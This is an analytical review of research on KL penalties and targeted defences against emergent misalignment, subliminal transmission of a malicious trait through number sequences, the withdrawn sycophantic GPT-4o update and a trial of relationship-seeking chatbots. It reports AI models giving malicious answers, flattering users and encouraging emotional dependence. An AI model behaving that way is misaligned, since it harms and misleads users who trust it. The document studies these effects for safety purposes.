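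The researchers' preferred defence is to select the extra data more carefully. They trained several deliberately misaligned models, then ranked harmless examples by how much less probability those models assigned to the answers than the aligned model did. They discarded refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. The idea is that a model can't fit these examples well while adopting the harmful trait. Adding 5% of such data reduced general harm by 94% on average in the 7-billion-parameter model and preserved in-field learning. In the larger model, 5% still left 4% to 8% of general answers harmful after legal, medical and security training, and it took 50% to bring that below half a percent.

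### A penalty on one trait

Harmful traits can spread even through harmless data. In the main experiment of *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a malicious system prompt wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out visible traces of the prompt and trained another copy of the model on up to 10,000 sequences. The second copy gave malicious answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

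The paper's explanation starts from the gap between a sequence's log-probability under the malicious prompt and under neutral ones. Averaged over the sequences the malicious teacher writes, this gap equals the KL divergence between the malicious and neutral teachers, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the output at all. As the student learns these sequences, it moves slightly towards the state the malicious prompt would have put it in. The gap for a single sequence barely predicted the effect of one training step (a correlation of 0.18), but across ten groups of sequences and 200 steps the correlation was 0.85. The data therefore push the student very weakly, and the effect accumulates over training.

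Whether the trait spreads depends on the two models having the same origin. In a separate experiment, a Qwen model trained on number sequences from a malicious Qwen model gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time. The rate was 0.4% after training on sequences from a malicious Llama model and zero after training on Gemma's. The researchers had even selected the sequences that the Qwen student most associated with malice. This is better evidence that shared parameters matter than most in this field, because the student learned the same sort of data each time and only the source model changed.

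The researchers then compared KL penalties of different strengths with a penalty on the malicious trait alone.

| Training | Malicious answers | Accuracy on number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.5% | 99.9% |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, β = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, β = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, β = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Trait penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

A KL penalty strong enough to remove most of the trait lowered accuracy by about 12 points, while the trait penalty didn't lower it. The paper treats this accuracy as fidelity to the task, but it is the student's score on the number sequences it trained on. A model can't predict sampled numbers almost perfectly unless it has memorised them, and the student went through the data ten times. Memorising thousands of sequences necessarily moves the student far from a reference model that never saw them. The 12-point drop may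 therefore overstate how much useful ability the KL penalty would remove.

The trait penalty works by measuring one direction of change. Before training, the researchers collect questions with both malicious and safe answers. They record how the original model's probabilities for these answers change when a malicious system prompt replaces a neutral one, and from this they derive a weight for each answer. Every five training steps, they use the weights to combine the student's current log-probabilities into a single number, $d$, which measures its drift towards malice since the start. The loss is

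$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.05\left[\max(0,\, d - h)^2 + \max(0,\, -h - d)^2\right],$$

where $h$ is a small allowance based on how much the measurement varies between questions. Within the allowance, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. A KL penalty charges for every change in the model's predictions, including the number sequences it is supposed to learn, whereas the trait penalty leaves those free.

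Without the trait penalty, $d$ reached 1.60 on average. With it, $d$ ended at 0.00, yet 6.5% of answers were still malicious, so the measure missed part of the trait. That rate had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three training runs, so the trait penalty is hard to distinguish from the strongest KL penalty by behaviour alone. Its advantage is in accuracy, but that was less clear in other settings. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points when the method was applied to harmless preferences for particular animals in a Llama model.

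In a control experiment, a penalty against a preference for owls reduced the preference from 15.4% to 2.0%. When the researchers shuffled the labels that said which answers mentioned which animal, the penalty still reduced it to 2.6%. A penalty on a random direction unrelated to the owl measure only reduced it to 13.0%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from holding the model's answers to animal questions steady in general, much as mixing in ordinary prompts does. The method also requires a developer to know which trait to guard against, as does the deduction for agreeing with false beliefs.

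### How robust are the effect and the defences?

Emergent misalignment varies a lot with the training data. In Kaczér and colleagues' undefended 7-billion-parameter models, the share of general answers that were misaligned ranged from 4% after training on insecure code to 26% after security training. Fine-tuning on harmless answers in the same fields produced at most 1.3%, so the harmful content was responsible, not fine-tuning itself. The general test has only eight distinct questions, and different questions could give quite different rates.

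Some 2026 work casts doubt on how reliably such traits spread. In *Weird Generalization Is Weirdly Brittle*, Wanner and colleagues studied a related effect, in which narrow training produces odd behaviour far outside its subject. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* cites their paper for the finding that this effect is brittle across settings. Consistent with this, it reports that a Llama student trained on a malicious Llama's number sequences became malicious only 0.6% of the time. If the spread is fragile, a KL penalty's success in preventing it is weaker evidence that the penalty can work against a more stable link, such as one between warmth and dependence.

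Other work suggests that gradient training naturally tends to produce this spread. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and others (2026) found general misalignment easier to learn than the narrow kind, because it requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and did not find one. The two views are compatible, because the spread could be the easiest solution for some models and datasets and hardly occur in others.

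Further training can undo these defences too. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and others also suppressed the spread with a KL penalty, but that it returned after a little more training without the penalty. BLOCK-EM, a different method from 2026, restrains selected internal features instead of outputs. It worked in short training runs, but the misalignment returned in longer ones, perhaps because training produced the same behaviour through another internal route.

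### Side effects of harmless tasks

Most developers don't train on harmful answers, so the effect of a KL penalty during ordinary fine-tuning matters more in practice. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless tasks such as school maths, using six training objectives, and measured how often the models chose answers typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased these traits once training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With a KL penalty, they found no statistically significant change at any training length.

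It's surprising that the penalty could do this with a coefficient of only 0.001. Kaczér and colleagues found that a coefficient ten times larger barely reduced the spread from legal training (25.3% to 23.5%). The code for the two studies may scale the KL differently, and a small drift on harmless data may need less restraint. The formula in *Objective Matters* subtracts the KL term from the loss, which would encourage drift, but this is probably a misprint because the text describes a penalty.

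The penalty didn't protect everything. Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how often prompts designed to bypass safety training succeeded. On the maths task, these prompts succeeded 11.5% of the time against the KL-penalised model and 8.5% against the ordinarily fine-tuned one, averaged over training lengths. The two methods were about equal on the other three tasks. Measuring only personality traits would have shown the penalty's benefit but not this possible drawback.

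Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured a much wider range of behaviour in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained small open models on maths and programming, then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. They varied the KL coefficient on two of the models. The average change from the original model across 112 measurements was as follows:

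| β | Average change (points) | Measurements that clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty reduced drift in unrelated behaviours, but even the largest coefficient left about half of it. Without a penalty, improvements were almost as common as changes for the worse across the four models in the study, and the penalty pulled both back towards the original model. The anchoring argument predicts this, because the penalty depends on distance from the reference model and not on whether a change is good. A developer who relies on the penalty is therefore assuming that the reference model's behaviour is worth keeping.

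### What carries over to reward-model training

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular texts, including wording that nobody cares about, so a KL penalty on those texts resists everything the training teaches. With a reward for warmth, the model only needs a high score, which it can get by more often writing warm replies it would already have written sometimes, and this takes less KL. A penalty of a given strength should therefore interfere less with the intended change under reward training, and there should be less incidental change to prevent.

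Elcock and colleagues provide some support for this. They also trained their four models with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the maths and code. The unrelated behaviours changed by 1.5 points on average, compared with 5.0 points under supervised fine-tuning without a penalty. Of 60 combinations of model and behaviour, 47 stayed within 5 points of the original by a formal test. But they describe their reinforcement learning as anchored by KL and report no version without that anchor, so the difference could come from the penalty or from the model training on its own samples. Because the reward came from a program, the experiment also doesn't cover a learned reward model's hidden preferences.

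Kaczér and colleagues ran one reinforcement-learning experiment with several KL coefficients, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths with a language model as the judge. The experiment tested only whether the penalty slows learning, not whether it prevents harmful traits from spreading.

| Training | Correct answers, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| No penalty | 90.7% |
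| β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| β = 1 | 61.3% |

The 3-point drop at β = 0.1 is about the size of the variation between the unpenalised runs. At β = 1, the model earned an average reward of 6.04 on held-out problems, less than the untrained model's 6.49. The untrained model also has a KL of zero, so it scores higher on the training objective than the trained model. With a KL penalty of any size, the optimum should earn at least as much reward as the untrained model. As in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation runs, a strong penalty seems to have disrupted training instead of simply limiting how far the model moved from its starting point.

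Emergent misalignment is also unusually easy for a KL penalty to suppress, because the reference model almost never shows it. The original 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful medical answers 0.23% of the time. Raising that rate to 51.7%, as in the undefended model, takes a KL divergence of at least 2.5 nats per answer. In the warmth example, doubling the rate at which warm replies encourage dependence, from 10% to 20%, takes only 0.04 nats among warm replies. With the same coefficient, the penalty for the second change is about one sixtieth of the penalty for the first. The 90% reductions in harmful answers are therefore a poor guide to how well a KL penalty would limit a habit that the reference model already has.

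## From warmth to dependence: the 2025 GPT-4o update and a trial with users

A reward for warmth would harm the lonely user in the chatbot example only if it made the chatbot encourage dependence more often and those replies made the user more attached. No single study has examined both steps. An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is relevant to the first, and a randomised trial from later that year is relevant to the second.

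### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that the company changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI had been trying to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, not specifically warmer.

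OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

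Changing the weights of the reward signals can greatly change a model's behavior by itself. Suppose 20% of the reference model's replies to users with a rash plan encourage the plan. The primary signal gives those replies 1 point less than replies that urge caution, and the users' ratings give them 1 point more. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, encouragement loses 0.8 points, and at β = 0.5 the exact optimum encourages the plan 4.8% of the time. With equal weights the two signals cancel, and the rate is 20%. This is a fourfold increase even though the new reward is neutral between the two kinds of reply, because the old reward had kept the rate well below the reference model's and the KL penalty now brings it back. If the ratings have 60% of the weight, the rate is 27%.

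The choice of reference model matters too. If the company instead measured KL from its previous release, which cheers 4.8% of the time, a 60% weight on users' ratings would raise the rate only to 7%.

These weights are invented. OpenAI published neither its real weights nor any KL settings, and neither post mentions a KL penalty or a reference model. So the episode doesn't show whether the behaviour came from a changed reward, a weak KL penalty, or agreement that spread through shared parameters to prompts where it wasn't rewarded. OpenAI's own explanation, a changed reward, is plausible, since Shapira and colleagues found that open reward models already favour agreement with false beliefs on about a third of prompts. But OpenAI said only that it believed this, and described no training run that changed only the weights.

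If OpenAI is right, the reward scored agreement here too, so the update isn't evidence against the anchoring argument. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns this kind of behaviour raises, but it didn't report whether the withdrawn version encouraged dependence more often than the one before it.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat quality and personality. It also ran safety tests, which concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. Staff who specialise in model behaviour tried the model. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic.

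The automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to the reward. It also counted side-by-side preferences and usage. If users like replies that are bad for them, both the reward and the test will score those replies too highly.

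An A/B test is also likely to miss dependence because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.03% of messages indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A test covering 100,000 messages would contain about 30 such messages. If the share of bad replies to them doubled from 10% to 20%, the test would record about 6 bad replies instead of 3.

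That rarity would also weaken a KL penalty, at least when traits share parameters. The doubling requires about 0.04 nats of KL on the 30 messages but adds only roughly 0.00001 nats when averaged over all 100,000, so the gradient that would undo it is very weak. This assumes that the training prompts resemble ordinary traffic. A developer can avoid the problem by including more conversations with attached users.

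### Whether users' ratings favour reliance

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about what users rate highly. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with distorted beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe forms occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. In one recurring pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and came back each time for the next instruction, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges.

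In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. A company that trained on such ratings might therefore reward replies that deepen reliance. But the comparison is between different conversations, while reinforcement learning changes which reply a model gives to the same prompt. People who discuss their relationships may rate all replies more generously.

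Another of Sharma and colleagues' tests avoids that problem. They gave a preference model (their term for a reward model) different replies to the same synthetic prompts. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes preferred the reply with more disempowerment potential. This is hidden scoring, on some prompts, of an attribute close to the one in the example. But a user handing decisions to a chatbot is different from a chatbot suggesting that it is better company than the user's friends, and the result doesn't establish the size or direction of the average reward gap for such suggestions.

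### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have counted how many of a chatbot's replies encourage users to depend on it, before and after training with a warmth reward and a KL penalty. The closest is the reinforcement learning run in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, which rewarded empathy, with smaller terms for length and response quality, and used a KL coefficient of 0.01. The researchers compared the trained model with the original on 11 benchmarks covering maths, logic, code, facts, honesty, sycophancy, safety, medicine and the quality of emotional support. None of these benchmarks counts replies that encourage dependence.

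The benchmark for emotional support could even hide such a change, because a judge that rates how caring a reply sounds may give a high score to "you can always come to me". Results from a single KL coefficient also can't show how much the penalty contributed.

So the evidence for the first step is indirect. It comes from the GPT-4o update and from the errors and sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. Neither case has a published measure of dependence.

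### A trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

The evidence on the second step is more direct. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-70B with different multiples of a relationship-seeking vector and measured how attached people became. (The lead author is not the Kirk who trained the summarisation models.) At a multiplier of +1 the chatbot joked, simulated emotion, claimed lived experience, confided in the user and acted invested in the relationship. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was unsteered.

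The main trial had 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), about 400 people per dose, and asked them to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

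The table gives the average difference between the two positive doses and the two negative ones over the four weeks, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
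| Relying on it for problems, decisions or information | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5. People also liked the strongest version less. The researchers compare this to the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause, and their calibration study suggests that incoherent replies didn't cause the drop.

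In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, however, rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder to leave it. The figure was one in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. The classification uses the direction of each person's trends, so it can include small changes.

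Relationship-seeking briefly improved people's mood after conversations. After a month, it had no discernible effect, good or bad, on their emotional or social health.

Most of these outcomes are self-reports by paid volunteers who talked to the chatbot for minutes a day. The one behavioural measure of attachment, whether participants chose to spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye at the end, was less clear. Overall, 44% did. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate dose, but many participants also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the positive and negative doses didn't differ significantly on average. The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can cause moderate attachment in ordinary adults within a month, but it provides less evidence about severe dependence or about people who were already isolated.

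### What the trial leaves open about training

The researchers set the doses by hand, with no reward model to score the replies and no KL penalty to keep the chatbot near a reference model. The trial is therefore evidence about how users respond, not about what training does. The researchers did fit the vector with a variant of DPO, on synthetic pairs that contrasted relationship-seeking replies with cold ones. But this trained the vector to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, so it doesn't show how far a reward for warmth alone would move a chatbot towards that behaviour.

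The vector also changed several things at once. A relationship-seeking reply is warm and may also invite the user to depend on the chatbot, and the trial didn't vary these separately. If ordinary warmth causes most of the attachment, a KL penalty could work perfectly and still not protect users. In the worked example, dependence would stay equally common among warm replies, but users would receive about twice as many warm replies.

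The model's sycophancy score on the researchers' benchmarks also rose, from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, while most other benchmark scores stayed within 2 to 5% of the ordinary model's between −1 and +1. Some of the attachment may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing more. Sycophancy may have risen because of how the model represents the two traits, or because the warmer replies in the synthetic pairs were also more agreeable.

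### Which dose would users' ratings reward?

The trial suggests where a reward based on users' preferences would lead, although nobody trained a model on these ratings. People found the 0.5 dose the most engaging, so a reward model fitted to such ratings would probably score that dose highest. Training would then discourage extreme relationship-seeking, but it would push a colder chatbot towards the moderate dose, which caused the most attachment.

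Current chatbots are already close to a dose of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found a clear rise in relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28. Moving from there to 0.5 would probably require little KL divergence, so a penalty of ordinary size would probably do little to prevent it.

The question a company asks its raters could matter more than the penalty. Relationship-seeking made the chatbot more engaging and likeable but not more helpful, so a reward built only from ratings of helpfulness might hardly push the model towards it. The timing of the ratings matters too. Companies typically collect preferences from single interactions, where relationship-seeking had an 11-point advantage in the trial. By the fourth week the advantage was only 4 points, so with a large β, ratings collected then would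 produce a little over a third of the shift that the early ratings would.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On the trial's evidence, this change would reduce the push towards attachment but not remove it, because people can be satisfied with a chatbot they're becoming attached to.

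### Emotional reliance as a measured attribute

A developer who measures dependence doesn't have to rely on the KL penalty to limit it. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. That is over a million people if ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues cite.

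The test uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and a language model judges whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of GPT-5 with an October version trained to handle such conversations better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) repeats the comparison and adds a newer model.

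| Share of acceptable replies | October card | November card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 50.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | not yet released | 94.5% |

The August model's score differs by 18 points between the cards, so OpenAI must have changed the test or the grading. Scores are therefore comparable only within a card, and within each card the October training made a large difference. OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies about emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real traffic. Clinicians judging 507 replies found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o gave. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics they reviewed.

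OpenAI's example of a good reply is warm. When a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the chatbot thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A chatbot can evidently be warm and still discourage dependence, at least when a company trains it to do both.

A KL penalty would have worked against this repair. Reducing unacceptable replies from 49.3% to 2.4% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.57 nats on those conversations, over ten times the 0.04 nats needed to go from 10% to 20%. A penalty that barely restrains a slow drift can make it much harder to correct bad behavior in the reference model if the reward for correcting it is small.

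GPT-5.1 Instant comes closest to a production test of the first step. OpenAI described it as more conversational than its predecessor, and the rate of unacceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. If the November test was about as large as the October one, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Early measurements on live traffic also showed an increase, but with low statistical confidence. However, OpenAI also changed how the model follows instructions and when it reasons before answering, and its score for conversations about psychosis and mania fell too. The card gives no training details, so the worse results could have come from the conversational style, another change, or less training against reliance.

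By September 2026 OpenAI had written the goal into its rules for the model. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI also trains Astra not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Emotional reliance is one of six categories in its tests for that group, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six.

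These tests deliberately use hard cases, many from conversations where earlier models did badly. The replies in the chatbot example could be milder and more common, such as a friendly sign-off that invites a lonely user to come back rather than call a friend. If graders don't count such replies as violations, they remain unscored, and training can still make them more frequent.
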